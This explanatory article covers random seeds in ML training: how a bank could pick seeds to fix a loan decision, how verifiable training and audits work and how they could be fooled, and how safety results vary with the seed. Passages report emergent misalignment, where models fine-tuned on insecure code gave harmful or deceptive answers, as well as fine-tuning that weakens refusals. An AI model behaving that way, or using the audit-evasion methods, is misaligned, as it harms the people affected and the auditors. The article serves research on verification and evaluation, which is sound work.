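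The bank must finalize $S$ before it sees $R$. Otherwise, it could add a space to the statement, get a new seed and try again.

The bank must also have no influence over the beacon. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) points out that if everyone who runs a beacon is corrupt, users have no guarantee that its values are fresh. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) suggests combining several sources, so that the result is random if any one of them is. This works only if every operator fixes its value before seeing the others, because otherwise the last one to publish could choose the result.

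Even with an honest beacon, the bank could publish 20 statements under different names, each leaving out a different loan record, and show the auditor only the one that led to a refusal. It could also abandon an unwelcome run and blame a power cut. *Randomization and Fair Judgment in Law and Science* (2020) says a draw is fair only if nobody can conceal its improper use. For the bank, that would mean listing every statement and restart in a public register. The earlier formula then bounds the chance of getting the rarer label, which is at most 27% with two disclosed restarts and an agreement rate of 0.9.

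### Seeds taken from a blockchain

A blockchain can supply the unpredictable value instead. It is a public record that many computers extend one block at a time, and in systems like Bitcoin they compete for the right to add a block by solving otherwise useless puzzles. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, propose that they train models instead. Each trainer's seed is

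$$\phi = \text{Hash}(\text{previous block},\ \text{trainer's identity})$$

Nobody knows the previous block before it exists, so a trainer can't submit a model prepared in advance. Including the trainer's identity ties the model to that trainer and stops others from claiming it.

For the bank's purposes, this leaves two gaps. First, the seed determines how training divides the data into batches, but the starting weights come from the task description. Whoever writes that description could look for starting weights that favor the prediction they want, although without knowing the batches they could only make it more likely. Second, a trainer who can register 20 identities gets 20 seeds to choose from.

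To reduce the computation needed for checking, the trainer divides the run into stages and publishes a hash of the weights after each one. A verifier secretly picks a few stages, asks for the weights before and after each, and repeats only those stages. If the verifier checks five of 100 stages, the chance of catching at least one false stage is 68% when 20 are false and 5% when only one is.

Zhao and colleagues accept that some cheating will go unnoticed. They aim for incentive security, which means that a trainer who skips work to save computing loses money on average. A manager who wants one applicant refused has a different motive and may accept a 5% risk of being caught.

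If all trainers are honest, a verifier earns just as much by approving everything without checking it. The full scheme therefore plants harmless deviations in the training and pays verifiers for finding them.

### Repeating a run on a different type of GPU

An honest bank could still fail an audit if the auditor's hardware rounds differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same seed, software version and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on one type matched exactly, but runs on different types produced different weights because each type adds numbers in its own order. Across five types of GPU, one of PyTorch's random number functions gave identical results from the same seed only for requests of up to 40,960 numbers.

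An earlier scheme accepted weights that were merely close to the trainer's, but other researchers showed how to forge runs within its tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues instead make the trainer's and verifier's runs identical. Both sides calculate in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each layer. The differences between their GPUs' results are usually far too small to change the rounded values.

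The exceptions are values almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers. If the method rounded to whole numbers, the trainer's GPU might get 2.4999 and round down to 2, while the auditor's got 2.5001 and rounded up to 3. The trainer therefore records "down" for this value, and the auditor rounds down too.

But the auditor must not copy every rounding direction. If the trainer gets 2.9999 and the auditor gets 3.0001, both values round to 3. The trainer rounded up, and an auditor who copied that direction would get 4. The trainer therefore records "ignore" whenever a value is close to its rounded result.

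The researchers tested this by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on Shakespeare. The trainer and auditor got exactly the same weights for every pairing of the three GPU types.

| Cost per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or records | 24 seconds | 8 seconds |
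| Trainer's time | 28 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Auditor's time | 31 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Compressed rounding record | 96 MB | 20 MB |

Storage is the main drawback. At 96 MB per step, the full ResNet-50 run (100 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 64) would fill about 7.5 terabytes. Nearly all of that is unnecessary, since the auditor had to correct only about 25 values per step. With slightly coarser rounding, the auditor didn't have to correct any values in these tests.

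If the final weights differ, the trainer and auditor can find where they first disagreed without comparing every step. They each store their hashes in a tree, in which each hash summarises the two below it, and follow the mismatch down. With a hash every five steps, the ResNet-50 run has about 15,600 hashes, and they can find the first one that differs in 14 comparisons. A judge then needs to repeat only five steps to see who is wrong.

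The rounding record gives trainers a new way to manipulate a run. A trainer who knows the auditor's type of GPU can enter a false rounding direction for a close value, and the auditor will copy it. Twenty such values allow over a million combinations, each leading to a slightly different run. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a minor risk, because changing the type of GPU moved the final weights less than 1% as far as changing the data order did. But Summers and Dinneen's one-bit changes had almost the same effect as new seeds, so a trainer could use early rounding decisions in place of extra seeds. An auditor with the same type of GPU as the trainer could prevent this, since honest runs on that type match without corrections.

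### What exact repetition costs at scale

More recent systems make larger runs repeatable. The table gives each system's overhead relative to its own baseline, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| System | What an auditor can repeat | Largest test | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Every step, on three Nvidia GPU types | 117 million weights | 1.2–1.4 times |
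| Donaghy and colleagues | Every step, on CPUs and on Nvidia or Apple GPUs | 1.6 billion weights, full training | 5.2–6.8 times |
| *CertiSum* | Every step, on AMD or Nvidia GPUs | 8 billion weights, 200 steps | 1.1–1.6 times with larger inputs |
| Liu and Sharma | A random sample of steps | 2 billion weights | Up to 1.19 times |

Donaghy and colleagues trained their language model, OPEN-1B, for about 28 days on 48 GPUs. An ordinary computer can't repeat the whole run, but it can repeat a single step. The team published the data, the code, a hash for every step and the full weights every 100 steps, so that many volunteers can each check a small part. The seed and the list of data files determine the order of the documents, however many machines share the work. A complete audit would prove which seed the team used, but not how they picked it.

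*CertiSum* is faster because it doesn't require the terms of every sum to be added in a fixed order. A machine that keeps three digits can add 100, 4 and 4 in any order and get 108, because no step needs rounding. The 4-bit numbers in this system are so coarse that ordinary GPU arithmetic is often exact too. The software checks for this with little computation and recalculates a sum only when it can't confirm that the result was exact.

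Developers also have commercial reasons to make runs repeatable. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues compare runs bit for bit to find faults in large language model training. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), DeepSeek made the whole training process for its V4 model deterministic.

Another option is to remove one of the random choices. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) replaces random starting weights with a fixed pattern, and this pattern was identical on four types of GPU. Someone still has to choose the pattern, and the data order still needs a seed.

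### Checking only some of the steps

For a model with over a billion weights, checking a sample of the training updates takes the least computation. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and repeat a random 1% of updates. Their system detected nearly every attempt to add enough undeclared data to do harm, because such data affects many updates.

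Changing one applicant's result may take only one false update, which a 1% sample misses 99% of the time. The chance of detection would reach 95% only with about 300 false updates. The manager could make a tiny change early in each of 20 runs, keep the run that leads to the applicant's refusal, and probably pass the check. The verifier also receives the starting weights from outside the system, so an auditor would need to confirm that they came from the public seed.

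An auditor could reduce this risk by repeating the beginning of the run in full and checking a sample of the rest. Kwok and colleagues found that small changes had much less effect after the first 0.5% of training. A later change could still affect an applicant close to the threshold, so only a full repetition rules out tampering. That takes no more computation than the original training, which is little for a small network like the bank's.

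A full repetition requires the auditor to see the loan records. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this, because it shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that publishes such a proof with hashes of the dataset and the starting weights. The system also publishes the seed in its public mode but hides it in its private mode, where outsiders can't check how the seed was chosen. These proofs have been very slow for neural networks. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes for one training step on 16 images, while their own method took six seconds for the same task.

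### Choosing the arithmetic after training

After an auditor has verified the network, the bank can still choose how to run it. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, studied what happens when only the arithmetic a trained model uses for scoring changes. They use the term "numerical execution contract" for a full description of that arithmetic, including the precision and the order of addition.

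Two language models, with 4 billion and 24 billion weights, made yes-or-no predictions about public records on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmissions. The table shows how many predictions changed compared with a high-precision reference. The last two rows describe complete setups that may also use different software or rounded weights, so the arithmetic alone may not explain those changes.

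| Arithmetic | Smaller model, 204,204 decisions | Larger model, 89,133 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 32-bit | 0 | Used as the reference |
| TF32, a faster format with coarser rounding | 41 | 23 |
| 16-bit | 586 | 580 |
| 8-bit | 3,654 | 3,059 |

Using TF32 on a second type of GPU changed 39 of the smaller model's decisions, compared with 41 on the first, but only about 22 decisions changed on both. All of the TF32 changes affected records close to the threshold.

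Differences between groups changed much less often. The researchers compared selection rates and error rates between groups, mostly against a limit of five percentage points. TF32 didn't change the result of any planned test. With 8-bit arithmetic, the larger model predicted that 54% of people were employed instead of 45%. The gap between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, so the model passed a test it had previously failed. When the researchers made both versions select the same number of people, the 8-bit version also failed.

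When Zhang and Chu retrained a small neural network with another seed, 6 of its 60 test results changed, which was a larger effect than TF32 arithmetic had. But a company can switch arithmetic after the audit without changing the model, and could pick whichever setup passes. Zhang and Chu call this "contract shopping".

They propose that the auditor, not the company, list the permitted setups before any scoring begins. The auditor would run the model at least twice under each setup, count the changed decisions and report the full range of every fairness measure. If a result depended on the setup, the auditor would test the setup the company uses. The extra computing is affordable, since a million decisions by the smaller model cost about $42 in standard 32-bit arithmetic and $10 in TF32. The bank could also include its scoring setup in the statement it publishes before drawing the seed.

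### What a verified seed leaves open

Public randomness can strengthen a stability certificate. Black and colleagues' theorem assumes that nobody chose the members of the selective ensemble. An auditor can check this assumption if the bank derives each network's seed from $S$, $R$ and the network's number.

For a single network, a verified seed shows only that the seed was chosen honestly. If the bank draws one seed from a beacon and the resulting network refuses applicant B, B knows that nobody searched for a seed that would produce a refusal. But 48% of the seeds the beacon could have produced would have led to an approval.

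## Whether a learned behaviour or internal feature recurs under a new seed

Applicant B wants to know about one label, but researchers often want to know what a training pipeline tends to produce, such as whether chatbots fine-tuned on a certain dataset become less safe. Finding a behaviour in one trained network shows that the pipeline can produce it, but finding out how often it does takes more training runs.

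### Underspecification

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues gave this problem its usual name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A pipeline is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the kind they trained on. The paper found that such models, which developers tend to treat as interchangeable, differed substantially on stress tests, which measure performance under conditions the ordinary test data don't cover.

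Language model research is especially prone to this problem because pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, is expensive. Hundreds of papers studied the same few published BERT models. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish claims about an artifact, meaning one trained model, from claims about the procedure that produced it. To support claims about the procedure, they trained BERT 25 more times with new starting weights and data orders. On most tasks the original model's score fell within the range of the new ones, but it beat all 25 at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than them at answering questions about a passage. Small differences in the training setup may explain part of this.

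### Why many test questions count as one run

Asking a single model more questions can't show how much other runs would differ. If a researcher trains $K$ models and asks each one $n$ fresh questions, the variance of the average result is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{question}}^2}{Kn}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\sigma_{\text{question}}$ is the standard deviation between answers from one model. Extra questions reduce only the second term.

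Suppose models from a pipeline give harmful answers 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between training runs. An estimate of that average from asking one model 1,000 questions has a standard error of 5.2 points, and asking that model more questions cannot bring it below 5. Spreading the same 1,000 questions over ten models reduces it to 2.0.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of counting related observations as independent. It recommends summarising each run by one number and calculating all statistics from those numbers. Saved copies of a model from different points in one run aren't separate evidence either, and *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them as repeated measurements of that run.

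Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap method accounts for both kinds of uncertainty. It draws a random sample of the trained models, with repeats allowed, and a separate random sample of the test questions, then calculates the average score. Repeating this many times shows how much the average could vary. To test a change such as a method for reducing gender bias, a researcher can apply it to each of the 25 models and compare each model's new score with its original one. This removes much of the variation between seeds from the comparison.

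Without such pairing, comparing two training methods can take many runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimates that detecting a difference of 6.3 percentage points in accuracy would take about 11 seeds per method, and detecting one of 3.2 points would take about 40. Some properties vary much less between seeds. When the study trained a model to reason in Greek with three seeds, accuracy varied by 7.7 points, but the model reasoned entirely in Greek with every seed.

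### Fifty pretraining runs

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, tested how stable pretraining is. They took five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and added nine new runs at each size to the one that already existed. The seeds changed the starting weights and how training grouped the documents into batches.

Most of the runs developed similarly. Accuracy at a given size was similar across seeds, and the models learned grammar and word meanings at about the same stage of training. Small classifiers could extract about as much linguistic information from one run's internal activations as from another's.

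Individual answers varied more. Van der Wal and colleagues compared multiple-choice answers using Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, the models agree on 62.5% of questions. Kappa had been higher, about 0.7, when the models had barely begun to learn, probably because they all started with the same wrong answers.

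Two of the 50 runs failed. Both were among the ten largest models, had sudden jumps in training loss, and ended with unusually low accuracy. This doesn't show that larger models are less stable, since two failures scattered at random among the 50 runs would land in the same size group 18% of the time. If one in five runs at this size fails, a researcher who trained only three would have about an even chance of seeing no failure.

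In the two failed runs, statistics of the weights departed from the usual pattern long before accuracy fell. These statistics were not much use as an early warning, because van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably.

### Safety after fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a general language model on their own data, which can weaken its tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much this weakening depends on the seed. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on each of two ordinary instruction datasets, using five seeds for each combination. They gave every model 440 unsafe requests and used an automatic judge to count how many the model fulfilled.

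Harmfulness rose substantially for all four combinations of model and dataset, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. The largest gap was for a Llama model fine-tuned for four epochs, which fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap may come from randomness in generating the answers, since repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores. A company that tested one model before and after a proposed fix could mistake this variation for an improvement.

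When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions, harmfulness rose much less, so the content of the new answers seems to matter more than the mechanics of fine-tuning.

These seeds varied only the last stage of training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 small language models and found that the requests a model refuses depend more on its pretraining run than on its data. They also found that repeating the same seed restored little of the agreement between runs. A safety result from one pretrained model therefore may not apply to another from the same pretraining pipeline, even if it holds across many fine-tuning seeds.

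### Emergent misalignment in two seeds

Researchers first reported emergent misalignment in 2025. A model they had fine-tuned to write code with security flaws began giving harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, the OpenAI model in the original study, and then looked for it in 12 open models.

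They fine-tuned separate copies of each open model on insecure code and on secure code, then repeated this with a second seed. Each resulting model completed 240 sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how many points lower the model trained on insecure code scored than the one trained on secure code.

| Model | Weights | First seed | Second seed | Significant |
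|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 | Second only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29 | Second only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00 | Second only |
| Seven others | 4–120 billion | – | – | Neither |

Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect consistent if it is statistically significant with both seeds, which is the case for 2 of the 12 models. This standard makes the results look more divided than they are. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points lower with the first seed and Qwen3-235B scored 1.02 points lower, but only the difference for Qwen3-235B counts as significant. All five models in the upper rows became less aligned with both seeds.

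The tests also compare the answers of one insecure model with those of one secure model. A significant result shows that those two models differ, but two models trained on secure code with different seeds might differ too. A researcher would need to know how much models differ between seeds to attribute the result to the insecure code.

Two seeds are too few to show how often the effect occurs. If it appeared in half of all runs, it would look consistent in a quarter of two-seed studies, inconsistent in half and absent in a quarter. The seven models without a significant effect could therefore still develop it fairly often under other seeds.

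Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping fine-tuning early as a remedy, but when to stop also depends on the seed. Models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came at step 24 of 40 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. A developer who chose step 24 after the first run would have stopped too late in the second. Checking alignment during every run would be safer than fixing the stopping point in advance.

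*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment by fine-tuning on narrow tasks, but found the effect highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples. Training with more seeds would not reveal this sensitivity, because every run would use the same examples.

### A robustness certificate covers one network

Even a property that a computer can prove may vary greatly between training runs. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on MNIST handwritten digits with different seeds. They stopped each run once accuracy reached 99.4%, and the final accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points.

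For each of 100 test images, they then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change of up to 0.007 in each pixel's value could alter the network's label. Across networks, the verifier succeeded for an average of 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. The best and worst networks were 83 points apart.

The chosen size of change probably explains part of this spread. When Le and Cao raised it from 0.006 to 0.008, the average share of certified images fell from 81.6% to 22.3%. Many images must therefore be close to the limit of what the verifier can prove, so a slight difference in a network's sensitivity can change the result for many of them. The verifier also had only five minutes per image, so a failed proof doesn't always mean that a harmful change exists.

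Each successful proof is valid for its own network, regardless of the results for the other nine. The pipeline's average remains very uncertain. With ten networks and a standard deviation of 28.9 points, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 75%.

Le and Cao compared this variation with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. Some of these improvements may be due to a lucky seed. But Le and Cao used ordinary training, while those papers mostly use special methods and other networks, so the seed may matter less in their results.

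A developer might respond by training many networks and keeping the one with the most certified images. Jordan found that lucky seeds barely helped accuracy on new images, so Le and Cao checked whether robustness carries over to new images. They split their 100 images in half and compared the networks' results on the two halves. For MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966, so some networks really were more robust than others. For detecting frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83 depending on the size of the change.

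Le and Cao conclude that choosing the most robust seed is unsound. This is right when comparing training methods, because the chosen network doesn't represent its pipeline. For deployment, their MNIST results support the opposite conclusion. A developer can reasonably choose a more robust network, as long as the verifier checks it again on images not used to choose it.

### The same label for different reasons

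When a bank refuses a loan, it may have to say which facts about the applicant counted most. Feature attribution methods score each input by its importance. A common one uses the gradient, or how fast the network's output changes as each input changes. Black and colleagues show that these explanations can depend on the seed even when the predicted label doesn't.

They prove that two models can give everyone the same label and still have almost entirely different gradients. Let a model approve when its score $h(x)$ is positive and refuse when it is negative. Take any other function $g$ that is bounded, continuous and made of smooth pieces. For any margin, however small, there is a model $\hat h$ with

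$$\operatorname{sign}\hat h(x)=\operatorname{sign}h(x)\ \text{ everywhere,}\qquad \nabla\hat h(x)=\nabla g(x)\ \text{ outside the margin,}$$

where the margin is a thin strip around the boundary between approval and refusal.

The proof adds a constant to $g$ to make it positive wherever the first model approves, and subtracts one to make it negative wherever the first model refuses. Neither shift changes the slope of $g$. Suppose the first model approves everyone with an income above $50,000, and incomes range from 0 to $100,000. Write $x$ for income in thousands and take $g(x)=-x/100$, which falls as income rises. The new model uses $2-x/100$ above the cutoff, which is positive, and $-1-x/100$ below it, which is negative. A steep line joins the two parts at the cutoff. The new model makes the same decisions as the first, but for nearly every applicant its gradient implies that a higher income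 lowers the score.

Nobody would build a lending model like that, so the theorem alone doesn't show that real networks differ in this way. Black and colleagues therefore compared gradients in the networks they had trained for their voting experiments. For each case, they listed each network's five most important inputs and calculated the share that two networks' lists had in common. As a baseline, they compared the lists for two different cases in a single network.

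| Dataset | Different cases, same network | Same case, new starting weights | Same case, one training record removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Census income | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Seizures | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Warfarin dose | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

On the German Credit dataset, two networks with different starting weights shared an average of only 1.35 of the five most important inputs for the same applicant, compared with 1.0 for two unrelated applicants in one network. Sometimes the same fact counted for an applicant in one network and against them in another. Explanations were much more consistent on the census data.

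Averaging the gradients of several networks made explanations more consistent, and abstaining on close votes improved consistency further on the German Credit dataset. However, the selective ensemble's guarantee covers only the predicted label, so an applicant could receive a certified refusal with reasons that would differ under another ensemble.

Unstable gradients also don't prove that the networks reason differently. In the income example, the two models make identical decisions, and the gradient is misleading. A bank could test an explanation more directly by changing the fact in question and checking whether the label changes.

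### Features inside a language model

Some researchers look for explanations in a model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another. Single activations rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites each list of activations $x$ as a combination of a few directions, called features:

$$f=\operatorname{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\right),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

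TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ to make the reconstruction $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible. One feature might be active mainly in legal text and another in lists of dates.

The autoencoder has random starting weights too, so a new seed can produce different features. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite an earlier finding that two autoencoders trained on the same Llama model shared only 30% of their features. They tested whether one training run is enough to predict which features will reappear.

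They trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on a Pythia model with 70 million weights, using three seeds for each value of $k$. They called a feature stable if both other autoencoders had a feature pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). They then predicted stability from six statistics easily calculated from one autoencoder, such as how often and how strongly a feature is active. The table shows the results for one seed.

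| Features active at once ($k$) | Stable features | AUC, six statistics | AUC, frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% | 0.868 | 0.606 |
| 128 | 55.7% | 0.863 | 0.678 |
| 256 | 3.4% | 0.708 | 0.599 |

The best single predictor of whether a feature would reappear was neighbour crowding, a feature's average similarity to the ten features closest to it in the same autoencoder. It had an AUC of 0.816 for $k=64$. Features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated features to be the stable ones.

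A crowded region might simply offer more chances of a false match. To check this, the researchers compared when the matched features were active. The matched features were mostly active on the same words, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-best matches had almost no correlation. The crowded features therefore seem to recur.

The predictions are less useful for judging a particular feature. The AUC leaves out features that reappeared in only one of the two other autoencoders, and these are probably the hardest to classify. Predictions for GPT-2, a different language model, were worse than chance (AUC 0.414) until the researchers rescaled the statistics for that model, which raised the AUC to 0.772.

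More importantly, these seeds changed only the autoencoders. The language model and the order of the autoencoders' training data stayed the same. A stable feature is therefore one that the method reliably finds in this language model, and it might disappear if the language model were retrained. To test this, researchers would have to compare which texts activate each feature. They could not rely on comparing directions, because two language models can arrange the same information differently among their neurons.

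*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) fine-tuned the detector under study again with three new seeds, trained a new autoencoder for each, and repeated its pre-specified tests of the features' role. By the paper's own criterion, the original result replicated for one of the three seeds. The failures for the other two were partial, since some of the individual predictions held for all three seeds.

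### Certified circuits

A circuit is a small part of a network that is responsible for a particular ability, such as recognising crocodiles. Methods for finding one usually start from a set of example images, and swapping a few images can change which circuit they find. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee against such changes.

Their procedure randomly deletes some of the examples, searches for the circuit, and repeats this many times. It certifies that a neuron belongs to the circuit if the neuron appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the searches, and that it doesn't belong if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise it abstains. If each deletion has probability $p_{\text{del}}$, a certified decision stays the same after any

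$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

additions, removals or replacements of examples. With $\tau=0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}}=0.9$, the decision survives five such changes. The guarantee can fail with a small chosen probability, because the procedure estimates the shares from a limited number of searches.

The random seeds in this method control which examples the procedure deletes, not how the network is trained, and the network never changes. Certifying a crocodile circuit therefore doesn't show that a retrained network would have a similar circuit, or that the corresponding neurons would be in the same places.

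### How many runs a claim needs

To test whether a behaviour is typical, a researcher can train the network $n$ times with different seeds and count the runs that show it. If all $n$ runs show the behaviour, then with 95% confidence its rate across seeds is at least $0.05^{1/n}$. If none do, then with the same confidence its rate is at most $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ once $n$ is larger than about 20.

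Two runs out of two thus support a rate of at least 22%, and Schreiber and Goldstein's two seeds can't establish a higher one for DeepSeek-V3.1. For each of the seven models without a significant effect, the rate could be as high as 78%. Five runs out of five support a rate of at least 55%, ten out of ten 74%, and thirty out of thirty 90%. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends at least 10 seeds and describes 30 as comfortable, but even 30 seeds can't show that a behaviour occurs in 99% of runs.

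The table gives the number of runs needed for three such claims, depending on how many exceptions the researcher is willing to allow.

| Exceptions allowed | More than half of runs | More than 90% of runs | More than 99% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 8 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 11 | 61 | 628 |

The same numbers apply to rare behaviours. To show that fewer than 10% of runs produce a behaviour, a researcher needs 29 runs without it, or 46 runs with at most one case. Two of van der Wal and colleagues' ten largest models failed, which falls just short of the standard for showing that fewer than half of such runs fail. With two failures, meeting that standard would take 11 runs.

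Suppose a company wants to claim that fewer than 10% of its fine-tuning runs make a chatbot noticeably less safe. It could proceed as follows:

1. Define a bad run before training, for example one where the chatbot fulfils at least five percentage points more unsafe requests than the original model.
2. Choose the number of runs and the number of exceptions allowed, here 29 and none.
3. Draw 29 independent seeds and complete every run. If the claim is about the whole pipeline, each run must include pretraining.
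4. Test each model on enough questions to classify it reliably, and count any run that fails or crashes as bad.

In the fourth step, if the company called a run bad whenever a test was significant at the 5% level, 29 safe runs would produce at least one false alarm 77% of the time. A larger set of questions and a stricter test for each run would prevent most of these false alarms.

The company also can't change the plan after seeing the results. Suppose it finds one bad run among the first 29, does 17 more without finding another, and then uses the rule for 46 runs. If exactly 10% of all runs are bad, a company following this flexible plan would wrongly accept the claim 7.2% of the time instead of at most 5%. It should either commit to 46 runs from the start or use a test designed for repeated looks at the data.
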